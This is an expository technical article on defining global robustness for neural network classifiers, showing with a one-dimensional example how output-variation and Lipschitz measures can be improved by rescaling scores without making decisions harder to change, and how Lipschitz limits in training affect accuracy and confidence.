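# Defining and testing global robustness so that a classifier cannot earn it by shrinking its scores

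## Scores, confidence and what global robustness means

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for an image. Modern classifiers are usually neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure fits to labelled examples. A change to the input too small for a person to notice can switch the class a network predicts, and an attacker can search for such changes. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples, and they call a classifier robust when small changes to an input do not switch its predicted class.

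Most work on robustness concerns particular inputs, such as the images in a test set. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a tool for proving properties of neural networks, distinguishes local robustness, which concerns one specific input, from global robustness, which concerns every input simultaneously. Global robustness is desirable for any system that will receive inputs its developers never saw, but it is surprisingly hard to define. The most natural definition rules out every classifier that ever changes its answer. A classifier can satisfy some of the alternative definitions by shrinking its scores, even though each of its decisions stays as fragile as before.

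### From scores to a decision

For each input, a network with $K$ classes computes $K$ numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one per class. These are the scores, also known as logits, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The results are all positive and add up to one. The probability of the predicted class is the classifier's confidence. However, in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) use "confidence" for the raw output for a class, which has no upper limit. A reader comparing definitions of robustness therefore has to check which quantity each one restricts.

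Softmax depends only on differences between scores: adding 100 to all of them changes no probability. The difference that matters most is the margin $m$, the highest score minus the second-highest. With two classes the margin fixes the confidence completely, because dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the larger exponential leaves

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}} = \text{sigmoid}(m).$$

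With two classes, a margin of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, and a margin of 4 gives 0.982. With $K$ classes, the confidence also depends on the scores of the classes below the top two, and for a margin $m$ it lies between $1/(1+(K-1)e^{-m})$ and $1/(1+e^{-m})$. For ten classes and a margin of 4, that is between 0.858 and 0.982.

Rescaling, which means dividing all the scores by the same positive number, preserves their order and therefore every decision. But unlike adding the same number to every score, dividing by a number greater than one shrinks the margin and, with it, the confidence.

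A small classifier illustrates all of this and will be the running example. Its input is a single number $x$, equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. There are two classes, A and B, with scores $4x$ and $-4x$, so the classifier predicts A when $x$ is positive and B when it is negative, with a tie at 0 going to A. The margin is $8|x|$ and the confidence is sigmoid$(8|x|)$, which is 0.982 at $x = 0.5$ and 0.520 at $x = 0.01$. The true labels are noisy. An input $x$ has label A with probability sigmoid$(8x)$ and label B otherwise, so about 982 in 1,000 inputs at $x = 0.5$ have label A.

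### Whether the confidence means anything

A confidence of 0.98 is useful only if predictions with that confidence are right about 98% of the time. This agreement is called calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define a perfectly calibrated classifier as one for which

$$P(\text{prediction is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

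If a classifier is calibrated, we expect 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 to be right. The running example is calibrated. When $x$ is positive, it predicts A, which is right with probability sigmoid$(8x)$, the same as its confidence. By symmetry, its confidence also matches its probability of being right when $x$ is negative. Averaged over all inputs, accuracy and confidence are both 0.913. No other rule could be more accurate on these data, because the classifier always picks the more likely label. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Sumler, Devlin and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same method to simulate predictions known to be calibrated, then adds known kinds of error.

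On real data nobody knows the true probabilities, and one has to estimate calibration from a finite sample. The usual estimate is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by their confidence, compares the share of right answers in each bin with the average confidence there, and weights each gap by the size of the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

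Guo and colleagues found that modern networks of their time did badly on this measure. A 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than an old 5-layer one, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the old network's confidence nearly matched its accuracy. The simplest fix, temperature scaling, often worked best. It divides the classifier's scores by a number chosen on held-out data so that confidence matches accuracy. Dividing scores is therefore an ordinary and legitimate practice, and it becomes a problem only when someone counts the smaller scores as robustness.

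The absolute value in the ECE removes the direction of the error. An overconfident classifier is right less often than its confidence implies, and an underconfident one is right more often. The direction matters for robustness because shrinking the scores pushes a classifier towards underconfidence. Dropping the absolute value gives the expected signed calibration error, but papers define its sign differently. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) uses positive values for underconfidence, while *LiST* (2026), a paper on training networks with limited sensitivity, uses negative values. The rest of the discussion uses accuracy minus confidence, so a positive value means underconfidence.

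Opposite errors can cancel in the signed version. Without the absolute values, the sum over bins equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, whatever the bins are. Suppose half of a classifier's predictions have confidence 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.6 and are right 70% of the time. The signed error is zero, but the ECE is 0.1. For this reason, Sumler and colleagues recommend reporting the signed figure alongside the ECE.

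### Perturbation size and sensitivity

A perturbation is a change to the input, and every definition of robustness needs a way to measure its size. For a single number, the size is the distance moved. For an image, there are several reasonable choices. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any one pixel, and the $\ell_2$ distance is the straight-line distance with every pixel as a coordinate. Changing each of the 784 pixels of a small image by 0.1 is a perturbation of size 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$ distance and 2.8 in $\ell_2$ distance, so a robustness figure means little unless the distance measure is given with it.

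How strongly do the scores react to a perturbation? The standard answer is the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the scores per unit of change in the input, over all inputs. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, state it separately for each class. A number $K_i$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the score $z_i$ if, for every pair of distinct inputs,

$$\frac{|z_i(x_1) - z_i(x_2)|}{\|x_1 - x_2\|} \le K_i.$$

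In the running example, each score has a Lipschitz constant of 4, and the difference between the two scores has a constant of 8. The output variation is the largest change in a score that a perturbation of size up to $\delta$ can cause at any input. It is at most the Lipschitz constant times $\delta$. In the example, it is 0.4 for perturbations of up to 0.1.

*The Price of Robustness* (2026) points out that the Lipschitz constant is ill-defined for classifiers with discrete outputs, so it cannot measure the sensitivity of the decision itself. In the example, the predicted class differs between −0.001 and 0.001, and also between −0.000001 and 0.000001. The change in the label stays the same size as the change in the input goes to zero, so their ratio has no upper limit. One therefore takes the Lipschitz constant of the scores, and rescaling changes those scores.

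The measure is also popular because it makes robustness quick to check. Leino and colleagues compute an upper bound on it in advance by multiplying together the largest stretching factor of each layer of the network. Checking any one input then takes almost no computation. The bound may be loose, but methods that reason about the decisions directly have needed far more computation.

### One input, then all inputs

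Local robustness is a statement about one input $x_0$: no perturbation of size up to $\delta$ changes its predicted class. In symbols,

$$\text{for all } x: \quad \|x - x_0\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(x) = \text{class}(x_0).$$

The example classifier is locally robust at $x = 0.5$ for every $\delta$ below 0.5, since the predicted class changes only at 0. At $x = 0.05$, a perturbation of 0.1 can change the predicted class. For $\delta = 0.1$, the classifier is locally robust at 90% of its inputs.

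Katz and colleagues list two drawbacks of the local definition. It covers only the points that somebody checks, out of infinitely many, and the acceptable $\delta$ differs from point to point: an input deep inside a class should tolerate large changes, while one near the border between two classes need not. The obvious remedy is to drop the fixed point and require the same class for every pair of nearby inputs:

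$$\text{for all } x, y: \quad \|x - y\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(x) = \text{class}(y).$$

Only a constant classifier, one that gives every input the same class, can satisfy this on a connected input space. Suppose the condition holds for some $\delta > 0$, and take any two inputs $a$ and $b$. Because the space is connected, we can get from $a$ to $b$ in finitely many steps of length at most $\delta$. Otherwise, the points we can reach from $a$ and the points we cannot would form two separate pieces. Under the condition, no step changes the class, so $a$ and $b$, and therefore all inputs, have the same class. A smaller $\delta$ requires more steps but does not change the conclusion.

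By the same argument, any walk between two classes contains a step that crosses a decision boundary. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) defines the boundary between two classes as the set of points where an arbitrarily small perturbation can switch the prediction from one to the other. Every classifier that uses both classes on a connected space has such points. The running example has one, at $x = 0$. The constant classifier that always predicts A is useless, but it has no boundary points, and it is perfectly calibrated if it gives A a probability of 0.5, since half the labels are A.

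Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove the same result and illustrate it with a classifier fitted to five numbers. The inputs 0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to one class, 0.7 and 1 to the other, and the fitted model classifies all five correctly by switching class at about 0.6946. The model is locally robust at all five training points for $\delta$ up to about 0.005, the distance from 0.7 to the boundary, but at the boundary itself it is not robust for any $\delta$. They conclude that any classifier declared locally robust is guaranteed not to be, which goes further than their proof. The theorem shows that local robustness fails at some input, but a model can still be robust at a particular input, as theirs is at 0.3 for perturbations of up to 0.39. The theorem does imply that a classifier found robust at every sampled point is not therefore robust everywhere.

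There are two ways around the theorem, but each has limited use. The first relies on digital inputs coming in discrete steps, which means the input space is not strictly connected. As Izza and Marques-Silva note, the negative result returns when $\delta$ is at least one step, and below one step there are no perturbations to be robust against. The second divides the input space. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier methods that compare two inputs only if they agree on certain categorical features. A classifier can then change class between categories and still pass, but it cannot change class in response to a continuous quantity such as a pixel's brightness, which is the case that matters most for robustness.

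### Several replacements and no agreement

The obvious definition is useless, so researchers have had to weaken it, and they have done so in different ways. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, found no agreed definition of global robustness. Some researchers use the term for statistics of local robustness over a set of test inputs, which again leaves other inputs unchecked.

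Katz and colleagues weaken the conclusion. Nearby inputs need to receive similar scores instead of identical classes:

$$\text{for all } x, y: \quad \|x - y\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; |z_i(x) - z_i(y)| < \varepsilon \text{ for every class } i.$$

This is a limit on how much the output can vary, and inputs on a boundary no longer violate it automatically. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) presents it alongside a closely related property, a limit on the Lipschitz constant. Other definitions exempt some inputs instead of limiting the scores. Leino and colleagues let the classifier abstain near a boundary, and Athavale and colleagues apply the requirement only to confident predictions.

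All of these are still statements about pairs of inputs. Refuting a global property takes two inputs that are close together and treated too differently, whereas a single bad input refutes local robustness at $x_0$. A verification program therefore has to analyze two copies of the network at once. In 2017 Katz and colleagues could verify local robustness for networks of several hundred nodes, but global robustness for only a few dozen. Verification now takes less computation. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) put the previous limit for confidence-based definitions at 15 neurons and handle layers of 500, which is still small compared with deployed image classifiers.

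Izza and Marques-Silva object to definitions that restrict the change in the outputs. Two inputs can have nearly equal output values and still fall into different classes, and in classification people act on the class. The running example supports their objection. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it satisfies the condition of Katz and colleagues at every pair of inputs, because no score moves by more than 0.4. Yet a perturbation of 0.1 flips the decision for one input in ten.

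Dividing both scores by ten gives $0.4x$ and $-0.4x$. This lowers the Lipschitz constant of each score from 4 to 0.4, and the confidence at $x = 0.5$ from 0.982 to 0.599. The boundary stays at 0, every input keeps its class, and changing that class takes the same perturbation as before.

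## How to test whether a robustness measure rewards smaller scores

Anyone who ranked the original and the rescaled classifier by Lipschitz constant would call the rescaled one more robust, although an attacker would find the two equally easy to fool. The same comparison works as a test for any measure of robustness:

1. Choose a number $c$ greater than 1 and divide all of the classifier's scores by it. In a neural network this takes no retraining, only dividing the weights and biases of the last layer by $c$.
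2. Confirm that no decision changes. If the classifier picks the class with the highest score, none will.
3. Compute the measure again, with the same perturbation size and the same thresholds.

If multiplying the scores by a positive constant $c$ improves the measure, a developer can get a better figure without making any decision harder to change. A pass-or-fail definition has the same flaw if some $c$ turns a fail into a pass. Definitions that apply only to confident predictions, such as the one by Athavale and colleagues, also need this test, because rescaling changes which predictions count as confident.

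Here is the test on the running example, with $c = 10$:

| Measure | Original | Scores divided by 10 | Under rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output variation of each score, perturbation 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | changes |
| Lipschitz constant of each score | 4 | 0.4 | changes |
| Variation of the probability of class A, perturbation 0.1 | 0.197 | 0.020 | changes |
| Margin at $x = 0.5$ | 4 | 0.4 | changes |
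| Confidence at $x = 0.5$ | 0.982 | 0.599 | changes |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.316 | changes |
| Accuracy | 0.913 | 0.913 | does not change |
| Distance from $x = 0.5$ to the boundary | 0.5 | 0.5 | does not change |
| Share of inputs whose class a perturbation of 0.1 can change | 10% | 10% | does not change |

The top three rows, which measure sensitivity, all improve about tenfold, while the bottom two, which describe what an attacker can achieve, do not change. Measuring probabilities instead of raw scores makes little difference, because as $c$ grows, the probabilities of all $K$ classes approach $1/K$, and then no perturbation can move them much.

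Rescaling improves the classifier's results on the sensitivity measures but worsens its calibration, which those measures don't include. Average confidence falls to 0.597 while accuracy stays at 0.913, so the rescaled classifier is right far more often than its confidence implies.

Dividing a classifier's scores by a number $\tau$ multiplies its Lipschitz constant by exactly $1/\tau$. *LiST* uses this fact in designing a training loss. Earlier versions of the loss divided the scores by an adjustable $\tau$, but *LiST* drops $\tau$ as a separate setting because changing the Lipschitz constant has the same effect.

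The test applies to the measure, not the classifier. It does not show whether a developer who lowered a classifier's Lipschitz constant did so by making its decisions harder to change. A measure can also pass the test without measuring robustness, as accuracy does, because rescaling the scores leaves it unchanged.

### The definition that limits output variation

Tools for checking global robustness have relied on output variation from 2017 to 2026, so it deserves the closest look. *Reluplex* introduced the definition alongside a study of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An ACAS Xu network scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn, and the system follows the one with the lowest score. In symbols, the output variation of score $i$ is

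$$V_i(\delta) = \max_{\|x-y\|\le\delta} |z_i(x) - z_i(y)|.$$

A classifier satisfies the definition if $V_i(\delta)$ is below $\varepsilon$ for every class. Dividing the scores by $c$ divides every difference between scores, and therefore $V_i(\delta)$, by $c$. A failing classifier will therefore pass if $c$ is greater than its largest variation divided by $\varepsilon$. In the running example, with $\delta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the original classifier fails with a variation of 0.4, but it passes after its scores are divided by 10, which reduces the variation to 0.04.

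An ordinary neural network's scores vary by a finite amount on a bounded input space, so scaling them down enough lets the network pass for any $\delta$ and any $\varepsilon$ above zero without changing any decision. On its own, this definition therefore excludes no useful classifier, while the definition it replaced excluded all of them by requiring identical classes.

Results from 2017 show how much this kind of test depends on the scale of the scores. Checking pairs of inputs was too slow at the time, so Katz and colleagues proposed an interim compromise of holding one input fixed and limiting how far the scores can move around it. They tried this on an ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary inputs with $\delta = 0.018$. Three inputs passed at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, four at 0.02 and all five at 0.03. Dividing the network's scores by three would make all five pass at 0.01 without changing the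 advice given to the aircraft in any situation.

Katz and colleagues considered this version better than one that requires the same class, because it also suits inputs near a boundary. The same-class version also has an advantage, because no rescaling of the scores can affect it.

### What the limit says about decisions

Izza and Marques-Silva's objection to such limits holds however small $\varepsilon$ is. The top two scores are equal at a decision boundary, so if the scores vary continuously, inputs on opposite sides of it can have arbitrarily close scores. In the example, 0.001 and −0.001 belong to different classes, but each score differs by only 0.008 between them. Passing the test therefore does not by itself guarantee that any decision will stay the same when the input changes slightly.

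A bound on how far scores can move shows that a decision is stable only when it is compared with the margin. If no score can move by more than $V$, the highest score can fall by at most $V$ while the runner-up rises by at most $V$, so the class cannot change wherever the margin exceeds $2V$. In the original classifier, $V$ is 0.4 and the margin is $8|x|$, which exceeds 0.8 when $|x| > 0.1$. This is correct, because perturbations of 0.1 cannot change the class of those inputs, which make up 90% of the total. In the rescaled classifier, $V$ is 0.04 and the margin is $0.8|x|$, so the rule again gives $|x| > 0.1$.

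The constant $c$ cancels because it divides both quantities. A certified radius is a distance within which the class provably stays the same. Rescaling cannot inflate a radius computed from the ratio of margin to sensitivity, for the same reason. Anyone who publishes a limit on how much a classifier's outputs can vary should publish typical margins next to it.

### Measuring the variation of larger networks

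Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, turned the yes-or-no definition into a measurement by looking for the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which a network satisfies it at a given $\delta$. Computing this value exactly takes too long for all but tiny networks, so they compute an upper bound on it.

It is hard to keep the computed limit on the output change from being far too high. Wang, Huang and Zhu give the example of a toy network with two inputs between −1 and 1, where a perturbation of 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.2. The older method runs two copies of the network side by side and links them only at the input and the output. If one simplifies the calculation by going layer by layer, the information that the two inputs are close together is lost after the first layer, and the computed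 limit is 1.5. Wang, Huang and Zhu add a variable at every neuron for the difference between the two copies and carry the range of that difference forward through the network, which lowers the limit to 0.3.

The new method took three and a half hours on a handwritten-digit classifier with 5,824 hidden neurons, whereas exact methods could not finish a network with 64 in a day. For one of the classifier's ten scores, the certified limit on the change was 1.521 when each pixel could change by up to 2/255. The largest change produced by an attack on the dataset's images was 0.519, so the largest possible change lies between these two figures. Even if the gap were closed, a classifier could still improve its result by shrinking its scores, because dividing the last layer by $c$ divides both figures by $c$.

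The definition is still in use. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tighten such limits by splitting a problem into cases based on the sign of the difference between the two copies at a chosen neuron. Together, their tool and the earlier one it builds on solved 319 of 817 problems. On the image networks, each problem covers only images whose pixels are all within 12/256 of one original image's values. These proofs compare pairs of inputs, as global robustness requires, but leave nearly all of the input space unchecked.

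Sampling takes less computation for large networks. In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) estimate the probability that a small random perturbation moves a class's output by less than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.07, a photo classifier reached between 99.52% and 99.91%, depending on the class. Shrinking the scores can inflate these percentages too. If the outputs are raw scores, dividing them by $c$ can raise the percentages but never lower them, because every pair of inputs that met the threshold still meets it. If the outputs are softmax probabilities, dividing the raw scores by a large enough $c$ takes every class to 100%.

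### Training and repairing networks to meet the limit

Once a tool can compute the limit quickly, one can also train a network to lower it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training*, built a tool called GROCET for both purposes. It works backward from an output $z$ and finds linear limits on how far a perturbation $\Delta x$ can move it:

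$$A\,\Delta x + b \;\le\; z(x + \Delta x) - z(x) \;\le\; C\,\Delta x + d$$

$A$ and $C$ hold one coefficient per input coordinate. If no coordinate changes by more than $\delta$, the output can rise by at most $\|C\|_1\delta + d$, where $\|C\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and the limit on its fall has the same form. The training penalty is the width of the whole range:

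$$R = (\|C\|_1\delta + d) - (-\|A\|_1\delta + b)$$

Training then minimizes the usual loss plus $\lambda R$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $R$ depends on the network's weights and not on any training example, so it applies to all inputs at once, but it contains no information about where the decision boundaries are.

Dividing the last layer by $c$ divides $A$, $b$, $C$, $d$ and therefore $R$ by $c$. The usual loss for classifiers discourages this shrinking because it penalizes low confidence in right answers, but the effect is weak at first. Consider all classifiers with scores $ax$ and $-ax$ on the data of the running example. The usual loss is lowest at $a = 4$, where the classifier is calibrated. Slightly reducing $a$ from 4 barely raises the loss, whereas $R$ falls in proportion to $a$. The best $a$ is therefore below 4 for every positive $\lambda$. The penalty makes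 this classifier underconfident without moving its boundary. Real networks can change in more ways, so training can move their boundaries as well.

Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes, and reported limits for two of its ten scores at $\delta = 0.001$. With GROCET's penalty, the limits fell more than tenfold, from 848 and 867 to 55.8 and 70.0. Test accuracy fell from 75.64% to 69.41%, while accuracy on the training data rose from 70.99% to 87.82%. The researchers suspect overfitting, because GROCET's penalty replaced the comparison network's standard penalty on large weights. The lost accuracy may therefore come from dropping the old penalty rather than from adding the new one. On handwritten digits, one limit rose slightly and the other fell slightly, while test accuracy rose from 95.80% to 96.88%.

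A tenfold improvement in the photo classifier's certified limit could have several causes. Its scores may have become smaller, or the calculation may have become less pessimistic. Attacks on the original network never moved either score by much more than 1.1, so the certified limit of 848 was about 750 times the largest change observed. Training could remove much of that slack without changing how the network reacts to real perturbations. The decision boundaries may also have moved away from the photos, which is what a user would want.

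The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because they don't include margins, confidences or distances to a changed decision. Even the improved limits are weak guarantees, because they can rule out a switch between the two classes only when one leads the other by more than 125.8 (the sum of 55.8 and 70.0).

In *REGLO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024) repair a trained network instead of training a new one. They search for regions where the output changes too steeply, then compute the smallest change $\Delta\theta$ to the last layer's weights $\theta$ that brings the variation in those regions below $\varepsilon$. They prove that this step always has a solution by giving one, $\Delta\theta = -\theta$, which sets all the last layer's weights to zero and makes the network give every input the same output. This would not count as a repair of a working classifier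 under any definition that took its decisions into account.

REGLO searches for the smallest change, so it usually stops well short of this extreme. Fu and colleagues tested it on a traffic sign classifier, in regions built from the typical pixel values of one class, with $\delta = 1/255$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. In one region, the certified limit fell from 232.3 to 7.6 and accuracy fell from 98.1% to 97.4%. In another, the limit fell to 2.3, but accuracy fell to 90.9%.

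Fu and colleagues also attacked the networks before and after the repair, which makes their evidence better than GROCET's. In the first region, the largest output change from an attack fell from 5.6 to 0.2, so the repair did more than tighten a loose calculation. But the certified limit of 7.6 is still well above 0.5, and Fu and colleagues measured how much the attacks changed the outputs, not whether they changed the class.

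Fu and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1, 5 and 10 on three security datasets, following earlier work. We can't tell which of these values is strict without knowing the typical margins.

They also use the definition as a standard of fairness: two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as age, must receive similar outputs. Rescaling undermines this standard too. A lender could divide its scores by a large number and show that applicants who differ only in age receive nearly equal scores, while still approving one and refusing another because of age.

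### When the output is a physical quantity

Bounded variation can still be a good requirement. Wang, Huang and Zhu apply their method to a simulated car that follows another. A network estimates the distance between them from a camera image, and a controller uses the estimate to set the acceleration. Their analysis of the controller shows that the car stays safe as long as the estimate is never off by more than 0.14. The network's largest error on unperturbed images was 0.0730, and its certified output variation was 0.0568 for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. These add up to 0.1298, which is within the limit.

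Dividing this network's output by ten would cut the variation to 0.00568, but the output for a true distance of 1.2 would be roughly 0.12. That error of about 1.08 is nearly eight times the controller's tolerance. The test ends at its second step because rescaling changes the output that the controller acts on. In regression and control, the units of the output fix its scale, so a limit on variation is the right requirement.

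A weak point in the safety argument is the figure of 0.0730, which is only the worst error in a dataset, whereas the variation limit holds for every image in the assumed input range. In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with attacks of the assumed size, the error stayed below 0.14. With perturbations of up to 10/255, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

Fukuda and colleagues give a similar reason for using the definition: a cruise controller's actions should not change drastically between similar situations. That reason applies to few of the networks they test, because most classify images and the ACAS Xu networks choose among five pieces of advice by comparing scores. Two almost identical encounters can lie on opposite sides of the boundary between a strong left turn and a strong right turn. A limit on output variation would allow this change in advice because the scores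 would be nearly equal in both encounters.

The effect of shrinking the output therefore depends on how the system uses it. If a later step uses the numerical value, shrinking it causes errors that somebody will notice, but nothing constrains the scale when the system only checks which score is highest or lowest.

### Robust classifiers with large Lipschitz constants

A classifier can have a low Lipschitz constant without making robust decisions. A robust classifier can also have a high constant, since multiplying its scores by 1,000 multiplies the constant by 1,000 without changing any decision.

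Liang and Huang (2021), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, prove a stronger result. They number the classes and consider a network with a single output, which assigns each input to the class with the nearest number. Robust accuracy is the probability that the output stays within 0.5 of the correct number for every perturbation up to a given size. The correct numbers fix the scale of the output, so the result does not depend on rescaling. Liang and Huang show that if inputs from different classes are always more than twice the perturbation size apart, networks with 100% robust accuracy can have arbitrarily large Lipschitz constants.

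A function can have a large Lipschitz constant and still be robust on real data, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose all inputs of class 1 lie below −0.5 and all inputs of class 2 lie above 0.5. Let the output be 1 up to −0.0005, rise linearly to 2 at 0.0005, and stay there. The slope in the middle is 1,000, which is also the Lipschitz constant. Yet a perturbation of 0.4 leaves the output correct for every input that can occur, because it cannot move any of them into the steep part. The Lipschitz constant covers all inputs, including those in the empty region between the classes, whereas robustness on real data depends on how steep the function is near the data.

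The assumption of separated classes fails in the running example, where inputs of both classes occur right up to the boundary and even overlap, so no classifier could reach a robust accuracy of 100%. Liang and Huang argue that for images the assumption holds for any perturbation too small to change the label a person would give.

Their experiments support this. They compared ordinary networks with networks from three methods of adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately perturbed inputs. The layers of the adversarially trained networks had norms (largest stretching factors) similar to or larger than those of the ordinary networks. Layer norms are also an unreliable guide to the Lipschitz constant. Liang and Huang prove that a network can have arbitrarily large norms in all its layers and still have a Lipschitz constant of zero, because one layer can cancel what another amplifies.

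## What limiting sensitivity during training does to accuracy, robustness and confidence

Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant during training affects what the network learns, so it can move the decision boundary, which dividing a finished network's scores by ten cannot do. Developers impose the limit either by building each layer so that it cannot multiply the distance between two inputs by more than a set factor, or by penalizing a high constant in the training loss. The limit may shrink the scores, move the boundary or both, but only moving the boundary can make decisions harder to change.

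### Any boundary is still possible

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows that a network with a small Lipschitz constant can still have complex decision boundaries. Every ordinary network has some finite Lipschitz constant $L$, and dividing its scores by $L$ gives a network with a constant of at most 1 that makes the same decisions. Béthune and colleagues also trained a network with a limit of 1 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, using random labels. It reached 99.96% accuracy, even though random labels contain no pattern to learn.

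They also describe an ideal two-class classifier whose score at each input is the distance to the most accurate boundary possible, positive on one side and negative on the other. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, no classifier is more accurate, and its certified radius at every input equals the true distance to the boundary. So in principle, limiting the Lipschitz constant to 1 does not have to reduce accuracy.

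In practice, networks trained under tight limits on sensitivity are often much less accurate than ordinary ones. Béthune and colleagues attribute this largely to the training loss, which depends on the size of the scores even though the classifier's decisions do not.

### How a tight limit changes what a network learns

Training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the right class. With two classes, if the right class leads by a margin $m$, the loss is

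$$\ln(1 + e^{-m}).$$

The loss falls as $m$ grows but never reaches zero, so once an unconstrained network classifies every training example correctly, it can always lower its loss further by scaling up its scores. Béthune and colleagues prove that driving the loss to zero makes the Lipschitz constant grow without limit. In their experiment on handwritten digits, the norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while accuracy on held-out digits stayed at around 99%.

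A limit on the Lipschitz constant stops this growth. If the scores together have a Lipschitz constant of $L$ in $\ell_2$ distance, the difference between any two of them can change by at most $\sqrt{2}L$ per unit of distance. The top two scores are equal at the boundary, so an input's margin is at most $\sqrt{2}L$ times its distance from the boundary. With $L = 1$, an image 0.5 from the boundary has a margin of at most 0.71 and a confidence of at most 0.67, however obvious its class is to a person. With $L = 32$, the same image could have a margin as large as 22.6.

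In the running example, limiting sensitivity only shrinks the scores. Suppose training limits the slope of the difference between the two scores to 0.8, when a slope of 8 fits the data best. The best classifier under this limit has scores $0.4x$ and $-0.4x$, which are the original scores divided by ten. The limit therefore makes the classifier underconfident but no more robust.

When the data are less symmetrical, limiting sensitivity also moves the boundary. An example's influence on training depends on how fast its loss falls as its margin $m$ grows. That rate is $1/(1+e^m)$, which is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.33 at 0.7 and 0.007 at 5. In an unconstrained network, easy examples soon reach large margins and have almost no further influence, so the hard examples determine the boundary. Under a tight limit, margins stay small and easy examples keep much of their influence. If there are many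 more of them, they can outweigh the hard ones.

A second small example shows the effect. Suppose 90% of inputs are at $x = 1$ and have label A, while 10% are at $x = 0$ and have label B. Let $m(x)$ be the score of A minus the score of B, and let training limit its slope to $L$. The best classifier uses the full difference that the limit allows, so $m(0) = m(1) - L$. Raising both values helps the large group and hurts the small one, and the loss is lowest when the two effects balance:

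$$\frac{0.9}{1+e^{m(1)}} = \frac{0.1}{1+e^{L-m(1)}}$$

Solving this for three limits gives:

| Limit $L$ | $m(1)$ | $m(0)$ | Accuracy | Position of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.34 | 1.34 | 90% | not between the groups |
| 4 | 3.28 | −0.72 | 100% | 0.18 |
| 20 | 11.10 | −8.90 | 100% | 0.45 |

For any limit below $\ln 17$, or about 2.83, the classifier with the lowest loss misclassifies the whole small group, although a boundary halfway between the groups would classify everything correctly. Raising the limit from 4 to 20 moves the boundary away from the small group towards the midpoint, so the classifier with the larger Lipschitz constant is more robust at the points closest to its boundary. At $L = 4$ the classifier is also underconfident, with an average confidence of 0.935 even though it is always right.

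Béthune and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with two classes, each split into a large group with 90% of its inputs and a small group with 10%. When the scores entering the loss were small, the trained classifier fit only the large groups, as if the small ones were noise.

The limit can also be tighter than its stated value, because developers usually control the product of the layers' stretching factors and not the true Lipschitz constant, which can be smaller. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) warn in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* that stacking layers with a limit of 1 each can shrink differences too much, because a layer's true constant may be below 1. For example, if each of 18 layers multiplied differences by at most 0.9, the whole network would have a constant of at most about 0.15.

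### Adjusting the loss to the limit

Since the trouble comes from the size of the scores in the loss, one remedy is to enlarge them there. Béthune and colleagues keep the network's limit at 1 and multiply the scores by a number $\tau$ before computing the loss, which is equivalent to raising the limit to $\tau$. In the loss that *LiST* builds on, $\tau$ divides the scores, so a large value has the opposite effect. Most software sets $\tau$ to 1 by default, and Béthune and colleagues argue that this default is partly responsible for the poor reputation of Lipschitz-limited networks.

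As $\tau$ grows, the loss rewards accuracy more, and the network may eventually overfit. As $\tau$ shrinks towards zero, the loss becomes almost linear in the score, so training maximizes the average score in favour of the right label. This also maximizes the average certified radius, if errors count as negative radii. But Béthune and colleagues prove that a classifier with the highest average radius can be wrong almost half the time, even on two classes that do not overlap.

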